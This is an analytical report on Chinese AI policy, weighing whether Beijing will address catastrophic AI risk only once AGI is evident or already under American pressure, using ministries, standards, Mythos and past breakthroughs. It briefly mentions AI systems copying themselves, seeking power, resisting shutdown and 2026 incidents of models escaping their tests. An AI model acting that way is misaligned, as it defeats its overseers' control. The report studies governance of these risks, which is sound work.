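# Does China take catastrophic AI risk seriously only after evidence of AGI, or already under external pressure?

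## The question, its terms and who makes Chinese AI policy

China is one of the two main centres of advanced AI development, along with the United States, and analysts disagree about what would move its government to act against the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some think it will act only once roughly human-level AI has visibly arrived. The China analyst Kyle Chan gives much of the reasoning for this view in *China is scared of AI* (2026): Chinese AI companies, short of computing power, believe that runaway progress is still a long way off, policymakers seem to share that outlook, and a government that sees no crisis coming has little reason to slow down. Others think American model releases, restrictions and diplomacy are already changing Chinese policy. One piece of evidence for this is a September 2026 article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. According to The Straits Times'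 *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chen wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

The disagreement matters a good deal in Washington. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work could keep up. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. American politicians responded by pointing to China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it was important to stay ahead. (Both remarks appear in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article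 in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in which Chinese experts argue that the two American camps share the aim of containing China.) The Wire China describes American companies making a similar argument, raising fears of Chinese AI to lobby against regulation, while policymakers hear that China has little intention to regulate and hardly discusses risk.

The case against slowing down AI development depends largely on the premise that Beijing does not share the concern about catastrophic AI risk and would continue whatever the United States did. If that premise is false, much of the case fails. If it is true only until human-level AI appears, joint restraint might be possible, but only after companies had already built the systems that people most fear.

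Beijing's response to Amodei supports either reading. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the state-owned China Daily called the slowdown proposal "self-serving" in an editorial, and a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of fearmongering. On the day of the editorial, an official standards body published a document warning that AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Amodei had cited the same danger. Deciding how much weight to give the editorial and the technical document takes some knowledge of the vocabulary, the offices and the kinds of text involved.

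### The terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, lasting societal breakdown or loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the system's own behavior. It includes both a terrorist using a chatbot to design a pathogen and an AI system working against its operators, and a government can worry a great deal about the first and very little about the second.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese texts use the phrase for risks of very different severity. The CAC, China's internet regulator, guided a 2024 safety framework that described a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for power. A May 2026 policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, lists "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities,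 according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That phrase also covers an agent that deletes the wrong database, so the frequency of "loss of control" in Chinese documents is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for its arrival, which is a problem for any theory that Beijing will act only once it arrives. Chinese laboratories also tend to mean something modest by the term. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main annual AI conference, found that they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. An official could believe that AGI in this sense is close and welcome it as an industrial upgrade, since the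 frightening scenarios mostly concern superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. Chinese developers have increasingly released their models this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. The difference matters for regulation because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded, so a safety check has to happen before release to cover people who later alter their copies.

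### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, discusses the one clause on AI *anquan* in the decision issued by the Communist Party's Third Plenum in July 2024. The Third Plenum is a leadership meeting held about every five years to set economic and social policy. The Party's official English version of the clause calls on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." If *anquan* were translated as "security" instead, the clause would read like a plan to guard networks and police speech.

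Sheehan interpreted the clause from its context. It appears under public safety, after food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological hazards, and the decision covers AI-generated content elsewhere. He concluded that the leadership had in mind large threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. That seems right, though it leaves a lot open. The clause directly follows a call for stronger cybersecurity. A later official explainer covered employment, privacy and international norms without explicitly mentioning frontier risks, whereas a follow-up article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology".

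The word "controllable" can also mislead. Senior leaders have said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and a Western reader who knows the literature on runaway AI may think this refers to that risk. Sheehan judges that the older uses were about China's sovereign control over the technology.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, gives an example of how the ambiguity of *anquan* can mislead. In March 2025 the CAC released *anquan* standards for generative AI. Under these standards, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and guard against 31 main risks, the first of which is violating "core socialist values". A China Media Project researcher put one of the sample questions, on democratisation in Taiwan, to a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the model answered that no such process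 existed. The standards would class that model as safe. It is therefore true that Chinese law requires "AI safety testing", but that statement is of almost no use without knowing which hazards the tests cover.

### Who makes the policy

The Communist Party, led by Xi Jinping, holds political power over AI. It works both above the state and through it, using direct reporting lines and Party committees inside each ministry. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan maps the offices involved but warns that parts of the map are informed speculation. The top Party bodies give direction and approval but seldom deal with regulatory detail. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, such as the 2025 AI+ plan for spreading AI through the economy. Ministries and agencies one level below it issue almost all the regulations.

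The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important of these for safety. It has written the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. It is both a state agency and a Party office. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a translation of a policy that the CAC co-signed, lists it as the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Xi used to chair that commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. China Media Project instead places the CAC directly under the Party's propaganda department, but the double name better fits Sheehan's account, which places it under the commission. The CAC was built to control online content and has widened its attention to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents only in the past two years or so.

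Two bodies under the CAC do much of the technical work: TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), they jointly published the second version of the safety framework in 2025, with help from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 has since set up a working group on AI *anquan*, which Sheehan expects to become central to how the state understands frontier risks.

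The other ministries come to AI with other jobs to do:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across government. The leadership gave it that role after ChatGPT exposed how far China lagged, and never announced it.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses, co-signs the CAC's rules and runs institutes that test and certify.
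- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going. Its part in regulation has shrunk since a reorganisation in 2023.
- The Ministry of Commerce deals with export controls.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, and its arms control department coordinates the subject.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. It is among the most secretive Chinese agencies, and China Leadership Monitor sees its political influence rising under Xi.

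Economic planners, censors and intelligence agencies will mean different things by a dangerous model. The state security minister's job includes writing about American systems that threaten Chinese infrastructure, so it would be a mistake to infer from this what the NDRC, the economic planning agency, thinks about slowing down Chinese systems.

Chinese scientists and scholars have more say in AI policy than their American counterparts. Sheehan points out that academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese executives are less eager and less able than American ones to steer public debate. Gao Wen, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, has lectured the Politburo on AI. Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar, chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has signed joint warnings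 with Western colleagues. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, collects statements like these as encouraging evidence. They show what advice the government hears, but not how much influence that advice has. Sheehan complains that the people in the Chinese system who are best placed to talk to foreigners often lack real power in it, and the advisers Western readers know best are, almost by definition, the ones who talk to foreigners.

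### Which documents count

The balance of political weight and legal force varies widely among Chinese documents. A speech by Xi or a decision of the Party's Central Committee has the most political weight. It signals the leadership's priorities to every ministry but does not require companies to do anything in particular. Articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, have somewhat less political weight. Table.Media's *National security* (2026) notes that readers generally treat them as political guidelines. However, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, some readers took this as the journal's own view and denied that policy had shifted.

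China has no comprehensive AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes how the CAC and other agencies have built on general laws with a series of binding measures for companies, each covering a particular technology. University scholars' drafts of a full AI law circulate widely but have no legal effect. Plans, "opinions" and guidelines fall between speeches and binding measures. They mostly instruct officials and signal to industry where rules may follow.

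A technical framework ranks low on both counts, but it is often the most informative text because it goes into detail, and its rank can rise. Sheehan and Singer trace one example. The first safety framework came out in September 2024 with no binding force. Four months later TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect. Labelling, which serves an older concern with online content, moved ahead before anything on loss of control.

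Top leaders can also adopt wording from lower-level bodies. In 2021 the science ministry's expert committee wrote that AI should always be under human control. Sheehan found the same language in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi introduced in October 2023, and Xi used it again in Shanghai in July 2026. His use gave the wording much more authority, but it was still hardly more specific than in 2021.

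### A ladder of seriousness

"Taking the risk seriously" can describe anything from a line in a speech to a cancelled product, so this report sorts claims about seriousness into six levels.

| Rung | What has happened when policy reaches it |
|---|---|
| Mention | An official or an official text names the risk |
| Analysis | An official body works out how the harm could come about and what might prevent it |
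| Voluntary standard | Developers have a written practice to follow and face no penalty for ignoring it |
| Binding rule | The law obliges developers to follow it |
| Enforcement | An authority checks, and blocks or punishes those who fail to comply |
| Real cost | The state or a company gives up revenue, speed or prestige to reduce the risk |

Political content stands high on this ladder. According to Chan, most new public-facing models must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Loss of control stands lower. Xi has mentioned it and the CAC's experts have analysed it. The May 2026 policy tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and The Standard reports that a mandatory national standard for agent safety is still being drafted. There is less evidence at the top of the ladder. Xi said on his visit to Washington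 in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, but Lee observes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

This partly explains how well-informed people can contradict each other. The Straits Times reports that Chinese authorities consider an escape from human control serious enough to plan for, and it is correct about mention and analysis. Chan doubts that they would accept a slowdown, which is a claim about cost. A claim can be true on one rung and false on the next, and much of the public argument consists of people using evidence from one rung to dispute a claim about another.

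The ladder measures conduct, which is an imperfect guide to belief. Chinese policy advisers like to quote an old Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and a government that accepts it could be afraid of advanced AI and still refuse to slow down because it fears falling behind the United States more. Conduct can also suggest a concern that isn't there. A rule that the CAC writes to stop cyberattacks may make a runaway agent easier to shut off, even if nobody intended that. Some conduct may also be hidden, since China has never announced which agency coordinates its AI policy and may also have given its laboratories instructions that no outsider has read.

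## Four explanations and what each predicts

The four explanations differ on what would have to happen before Beijing made real sacrifices to reduce catastrophic AI risk: (1) AGI would have to appear, (2) foreigners would have to apply pressure, (3) the danger would have to show up inside China, or (4) Chinese experts would have to finish the slow work of persuasion they began years ago. Few analysts accept any of these without qualification, and some combine parts of two.

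### The threshold view

The threshold view is that Chinese policy on catastrophic risk will change only when AGI-level capability is evident. It depends on four premises:

1. Chinese policymakers do not expect AGI soon.
2. They will not pay to avert a danger that looks remote.
3. When AGI arrives, they will recognise it.
4. Having recognised it, they will respond with caution.

Chan has argued for the first two. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) he found that Beijing, unlike Washington, does not seem focused on a race to AGI, and in his September article he asked why the Chinese would agree to a slowdown if they see no crisis coming. But he does not hold the threshold view. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) he writes that policymakers can take large-scale AI risks more seriously without being "AGI-pilled" (convinced that AGI is close). Few if any people have defended the "only"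 in the threshold view in print, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as any particular analyst's position.

The premise about expectations is contested. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the party-state already regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a remark by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty, which is weak evidence of what officials think. Martin Chorzempa, an economist interviewed for Derek Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), calls himself an outlier for believing that Chinese firms are more convinced of AGI than most people suppose, but that is also a claim about firms rather than officials.

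The premise that Beijing will recognize AGI is also doubtful, for a different reason. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident and every solved mathematics problem into a story about whether AGI is near, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, Beijing may never decide that AGI has arrived. It could respond to a model that finds software flaws, then to a model that runs a laboratory, without ever asking whether either one is AGI.

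In one version of this view, even AGI would not make China take catastrophic risk seriously. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and rounding up those responsible. In Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian summary of the same reporting, one interviewee points out that the authorities can cut the power to an entire city and wonders how anyone would persuade the Party to fear something inside a computer. An official who thinks this way could expect AGI and remain calm, but a failed attempt to shut down an AI would change his mind.

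### The pressure view

The pressure view is that foreign model releases and US actions are already changing Chinese policy. The reasoning is that governments rarely act on abstract warnings, and a rival's powerful model is a very concrete one.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, comes closest to making this case. It argues that rules for new technologies have come more from shocks than from years of debate. The Cuban Missile Crisis led towards the test ban treaty, Chernobyl led to international reporting of nuclear accidents, and Edward Snowden's leaks sped up the push for "data sovereignty". Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, may be playing a similar role.

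However, most of the article's causal claims are about Washington. It suggests that Mythos alarmed the US government, and that this alarm pushed it to seek talks with China. On the Chinese side, the article mostly describes reasons for distrust. An explanation of why the US sought talks doesn't show that Mythos changed what Beijing requires of its own companies.

### The domestic-interest view

On this view, Beijing acts once it sees a risk as a threat to China itself, whether or not it believes AGI is near. Chan, its clearest advocate, argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, a lesson he draws from China's change of mind on climate change. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, reaches a similar position from the diplomatic side. He expects each country to reduce the risks because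 it believes its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does, and says the decisions with the most impact will come from within the two countries.

AI's effect on employment is a small example of how this could work. Chinese officials had long assumed that the economy would absorb workers displaced by technology. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan identifies the rollout of robotaxis in Wuhan as a key turning point in policymakers' thinking. The local dispute over the robotaxis changed their thinking after forecasts had failed to do so.

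This view is hard to test because almost every government action serves some national interest, so an analyst can explain even a response to American pressure as self-interest after the fact. To be testable, it must predict the order in which risks get attention, starting with those that would hurt China or the Party soonest. The state security minister's September essay fits such an order. According to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*, the essay put threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, and cyber threats second. It did not mention human extinction.

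### The gradual build-up view

The last explanation is that Chinese scientists, standards bodies and officials have raised concerns gradually, and that foreign events have mainly affected the pace. Sheehan's 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment described a shift over two years in research papers, public statements and government documents. Brian Tse, who runs the safety consultancy Concordia AI, gives a similar account in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that covers pre-release testing and national standards that explicitly address loss of control.

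Sheehan told the Center for Humane Technology that his research method is to take a finished Chinese regulation and try to trace each idea in it back in time. If a clause on loss of control first appeared in a Chinese scholar's paper two years before an American release, the release was not the source of the clause, though it may have sped up its adoption.

A lack of independent funding makes the build-up slower and harder to see in China than it would be elsewhere. In the autumn of 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. Charities work under Party leadership, a 2016 law restricts foreign funding, and rich donors mostly give to education. The work therefore falls to state-backed bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab, whose head also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the standards committee. The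 small number of independent researchers is poor evidence that nobody cares, because Chinese charity law would keep the field small anyway.

Sheehan appears under both the domestic-interest and gradual views. They can both be true, because the first is about China's motive for taking the risk seriously and the second is about how it comes to do so. The threshold and pressure views are harder to combine, since under the threshold view nothing important has happened yet.

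### Five kinds of pressure

"External pressure" covers at least five things: fear that a foreign model could be used as a weapon, denial of access or chips, diplomatic demands, imitation of foreign rules, and reputation. These can push policy in opposite directions.

Fear is the most direct explanation. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, writes that Chinese officials see Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon. A government that fears this has good reason to patch its networks and equally good reason to want a similar model. Neither patching nor building one would do much about the risk that a Chinese model escapes from a Chinese laboratory.

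The same officials resent that Anthropic denies China access to the model even for ordinary use, so the model creates pressure through both fear and lack of access. Export controls on chips limit what Chinese companies can build, which may reduce the danger without changing anyone's mind, but they also damage cooperation. The Wire China lists them among the obstacles to joint work on AI governance, along with the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes and the US decision to put a leading Beijing laboratory on a trade blacklist.

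Denial may also weaken regulation inside China. A history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds a cycle in which the leadership loosens rules to encourage growth when it feels technologically vulnerable, then reasserts control when it feels strong. If this pattern holds for catastrophic risks, an American success that makes China look technologically behind should make Beijing more permissive, which is nearly the opposite of what the pressure view predicts.

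Diplomatic demands are the kind of pressure most likely to backfire. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe the United States seeks guardrails when its lead is small and relies on restrictions when its lead is large. Anyone who believes this would take an American request for safety talks as a sign that China is catching up, not as evidence of danger. Some Chinese experts also worry that joint testing would let American intelligence inspect Chinese models, and others worry that Congress could later undo a president's agreement. State media were similarly suspicious of the September slowdown proposal. According to the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

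Imitation provokes much less resistance because nobody has to concede anything. Sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek-R1's release in early 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, these strongly resembled the commitments that companies from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. Sheehan says that China's policy community has no trouble adapting good American ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wants a verified deal to slow AI development, says in Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. This approach requires an American rule for China to copy.

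Concern for reputation tends to produce institutions and speeches, and a country can satisfy it with few resources. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper concluded that the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. ChinaTalk adds that it began as a network of people already employed elsewhere, without its own budget or staff.

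### Pressure and evidence arrive together

These explanations are hard to tell apart mainly because an American frontier release is both external pressure and evidence of what AI can do. Chinese officials learned from Mythos that an American company had a powerful tool for breaking into computer systems, and also that such a tool was possible. An official who cared only about the American threat and one who had just become frightened of AI in general could have written the same memo in response.

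An American release also indicates what Chinese models may soon be able to do. Geopolitechs cites estimates that Chinese models were roughly seven or eight months behind the American frontier in the spring of 2026. With a gap that short, a Chinese company may well release a model with the same capabilities online within a year, and Chinese criminals could use it against Chinese banks. So the domestic-interest view also predicts a response to Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* makes the related point that neither country can separate gains in capability from gains in vulnerability.

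It follows that "Beijing reacted after Mythos" does little to settle the dispute. Three other kinds of observation do more.

One is American action that puts pressure on Beijing but reveals no new AI capability, such as a chip restriction, a blacklisting or a chief executive's appeal. If Chinese safety rules tighten after such action, that supports the pressure view, and the threshold view cannot explain it. Amodei's slowdown proposal is a fairly good example, although it came after months of incidents involving American models. The immediate public response was hostile. A standards body warned of recursive self-improvement at the same time, but it had probably begun drafting its warning before Amodei spoke, which favours the gradual view.

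A second possible trigger is a new capability in a Chinese model. This involves no foreign threat, so a strict response would suggest that Beijing fears the technology itself. In July 2026 ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined what would happen when a Chinese company matched Mythos, and four of its writers put probabilities on three outcomes.

| Outcome | Four writers' estimates | Average |
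|---|---|---|
| The company releases the model with little interference | 20%, 45%, 35%, 30% | 32.5% |
| Ministries and trusted companies get access first, others later | 65%, 45%, 45%, 25% | 45% |
| The state keeps the model secret | 15%, 10%, 20%, 45% | 22.5% |

The writer who rated an open release as highly as a staged one had just seen Kimi K3, a powerful open model, released without any visible close scrutiny. Reuters had reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models. A limit that kept models from foreigners but let Chinese companies use them freely would protect China's advantage without addressing loss of control, since a system can escape from a domestic data centre as easily as from a foreign one.

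The third observation is whether the response addresses cyberattack or loss of control. Any government would want rules that make power companies fix their software after Mythos, whatever it thought about AGI. Rules that make developers test whether a model resists shutdown, or that limit AI systems doing AI research, are much harder to explain as defence against the United States. The 2026 break-ins by American models that escaped their tests are useful evidence because they showed that developers can lose control of a system, and nobody in Washington had aimed them at China. Chan reports that a senior official at the CAC cited the break-ins when warning of "extreme loss of control".

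### What each view predicts

| View | Timing | Content | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Little change until AGI is evident, then a sharp one | Loss of control and self-improvement, once they look real | Close to nothing beforehand, possibly very high afterwards |
| Pressure | Soon after American releases, restrictions or talks, fading as the pressure eases | Whatever the foreign event brought up, such as cyber defence after Mythos | Enough to meet the threat or satisfy the other side |
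| Domestic interest | After an accident or an official study shows harm to China | Social stability, jobs and cyberattack first; loss of control once it affects Chinese systems | Can be high without any belief in AGI |
| Gradual build-up | Steady, with drafts that predate the foreign event | More detail in each version, in wording that goes back to Chinese experts | Rises slowly and may stall at voluntary standards |

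The timing column is the easiest to misuse. *Technological trade-offs*, an article from April 2026, found a muted reaction in China to the first news of Mythos. The state security minister's article naming the model came in September. A supporter of the pressure view can call that five-month gap prompt for a large bureaucracy, and a critic can call it slow for a government that believes a rival has a new weapon. American companies release models every few weeks, so unless somebody sets the permitted delay in advance, almost any Chinese policy can be counted as a response to some American release.

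Expensive action to reduce risk is more informative but rarer. Only the threshold view rules it out before AGI, so a single clear case would be strong evidence against that view. An example would be a Chinese company forgoing a profitable release because of loss-of-control risk, with the government's agreement. The absence of such cases is weaker evidence for the threshold view, because a gradual build-up that had only reached voluntary standards would also produce none.

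### Updating the odds

A short calculation shows how much these observations differ in value. Take a reader who considers only the pressure view and the domestic-interest view and thinks them equally likely, so that the odds are 1 to 1. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the pressure view is right ÷ probability if the domestic-interest view is right)

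The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the pressure view and the domestic-interest view are equally likely, and Beijing then tightens its cybersecurity rules for AI three months after an American release. The reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening under the pressure view and a 50% chance under the domestic-interest view, which also predicts a response because the release shows what criminals could soon do inside China. The odds become 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1, in favor of the pressure view, and its probability rises from 50% to about 55%.

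Now suppose that a Chinese laboratory builds an equally capable model in a month when Washington has done nothing new, and Beijing holds back the model's release. The reader gives Beijing's decision a 20% chance under the pressure view and a 60% chance under the domestic-interest view. The ratio is one third, so the odds fall to 0.4 to 1 and the probability of the pressure view drops to about 29%.

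The headline event barely changed the reader's estimate, while the event that few foreigners would notice changed it a lot. The 29% compares only two of the four explanations and would shrink if the other two were included. Multiplying the ratios is also valid only if the second observation adds new information. If both decisions came from one plan that the CAC had drafted a year earlier, the second adds little evidence to the first, and its ratio should be closer to 1.

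### Would evidence of AGI make Beijing careful?

The threshold view's final premise, that recognition leads to caution, may be its weakest. Evidence that AGI is close also suggests that a decisive advantage may be close, so a government could respond by racing.

Much American writing assumes that China would respond to external pressure by racing to develop AI. Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay, argues that superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in the running. In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China realises that it is falling behind and, without needing proof of AGI, sends all its new AI chips to one giant complex, which comes to hold 10% of the world's AI computing power. Hanania points out that Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a Chinese state competent enough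 to see AI's potential and direct resources to it. Some testimony from inside China also supports the racing response. A government adviser quoted in *Technological trade-offs* said that the Party would put its technological goals above all else if forced to choose, and that winning the AI race was "life or death".

China might also keep an AGI breakthrough secret, and American plans could encourage it to. A report by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse how it might halt a Chinese AGI project, and prepare to steal the technology if China builds it first. A Chinese official who read this would have a strong reason to say nothing about a breakthrough. China has also hidden strategic programmes before. The ChinaTalk writer who thought a secret model was the most likely outcome cited the country's early nuclear and satellite work, and noted that no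 outsider has a confident estimate of how much AI computing power China has. She thought the small number of star researchers would be harder to hide than the computers.

On the other side, the case for racing depends on a belief that the winner takes everything, which Chinese leaders may not hold. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts it himself, and that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence could neutralise another country's arsenal. In February 2026 Chan named three signs of a state-led sprint and found none of them: a rush to import the best American chips, a government takeover of private data centres, and a turn from open models to closed ones.

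The sign about closed models has become less certain. Chinese laboratory leaders told Asia Society in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, while the press was reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of the best ones. Closing a model is also hard to interpret, because a government might do it out of caution or ambition. How the state then uses the model would help show which. If the security services use it to attack foreign networks while researchers build its successor at full speed, Beijing has recognised the capability but has not become careful about it.

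### Is Chinese safety talk free?

A more cynical view is that none of the four explanations is needed, because Chinese officials give up nothing by talking about AI risk. China trails the United States, and a call for restraint constrains whichever country is ahead. It also promotes China's image as the responsible power, and it requires no sacrifice from Chinese companies, which could not yet build the dangerous system. On this account, the same officials would drop the subject if China took the lead.

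This explanation is partly persuasive. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security, which gives them a convenient reason to leave the expensive research to others. The explanation also accounts for why, as ChinaTalk observes, people tend to claim once or twice a year, when Xi or another senior figure gives a speech, that China has become serious about safety.

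But the cynical account does not easily explain what happened in September 2026. If restraint mainly burdens the leader, Beijing should have welcomed Amodei's proposal, but state media attacked it. A cynic can reply that the proposal would have required China to slow down as well, and that the attack shows how quickly Beijing's enthusiasm disappears when restraint would also burden China. That is a fair reply, but a cynic who makes it concedes that Beijing does not simply endorse restraint whenever doing so commits it to nothing. Distrust of Amodei seems to have mattered as well.

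The cynical account also predicts that talk of safety will fade as China catches up, and that no binding rules will replace it. The cycle described in the Carnegie Endowment history suggests the opposite, since the leadership has tightened control over technology companies when it felt strong. But those controls mostly concerned information and political power, and a confident leadership could extend them much further without requiring any company to show that it can shut down its model.

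## How China responded to earlier AI breakthroughs and to climate change

Three AI systems had surprised Chinese policymakers before Claude Mythos appeared: Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, and DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. The first two were foreign and R1 was Chinese, so comparing them gives some idea of whether Beijing reacts to a rival's success or to the technology itself. Climate change is a looser comparison, a global danger that Chinese leaders long treated as mainly other countries' responsibility and later made a national priority.

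| Breakthrough | Main policy response | Lag | Aim | Risks named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, March 2016 | National AI plan, July 2017 | 16 months | Development | Jobs, privacy, law, international norms |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Draft rules and a Politburo statement, April 2023; final rules, July 2023 | 4½ to 7½ months | Content control and development | Political content, false information, discrimination, privacy |
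| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Politburo study session, April 2025 | 3 months | Development, with stronger language on safety | "Unprecedented" risks, unspecified |

None of these responses restrained Chinese developers for the sake of catastrophic risk, but three cases are too few to establish a rule. Even if each breakthrough had a 50% chance of leading to such restraint, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of the three did. The sample is also biased, because people remember these releases partly for the policies that followed. And since none of the three systems was AGI, they can't refute the threshold view that little will happen before AGI. The cases are more useful for showing how long Chinese agencies take to act, where they get their ideas and what they do first when a new system surprises them.

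### AlphaGo and the national AI plan

AlphaGo was a program that played the board game Go. It beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

The plan was overwhelmingly about growth. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), it aimed for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. It also named risks, including changes to employment, violations of privacy, and strain on the law and international norms. Officials were to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan listed "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines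 turning against human purposes, as a problem for countries to study together. It called for laws and safety assessments, but the Carnegie Endowment history describes heavy investment and minimal regulation over the next few years.

The evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan is weaker than the coverage suggests, because several outlets rely on the same two unnamed professors. The professors, who had advised the government, told The New York Times that Lee's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians and called it a sort of "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) reprints the Times report, while Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeat its account and credit the Times.

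Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, later popularised a version in which Ke Jie's defeat was the Sputnik moment. But the State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017, about six weeks after Ke lost, which was hardly enough time for officials to draft a national strategy of that scope.

The plan's wording suggests a Chinese source. In 2016 Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposed a national push for what he called "AI 2.0". *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, human-machine hybrid intelligence and autonomous systems as keywords. The 2017 plan divides AI into almost exactly the same five fields. Pan then became head of the plan's advisory committee, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. His paper doesn't show that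 the work started before AlphaGo, since both date from 2016. A paper by Chinese AI pioneers, described in Synced (2020), dates the plan's period from 2015, which is weak evidence that the work did start earlier.

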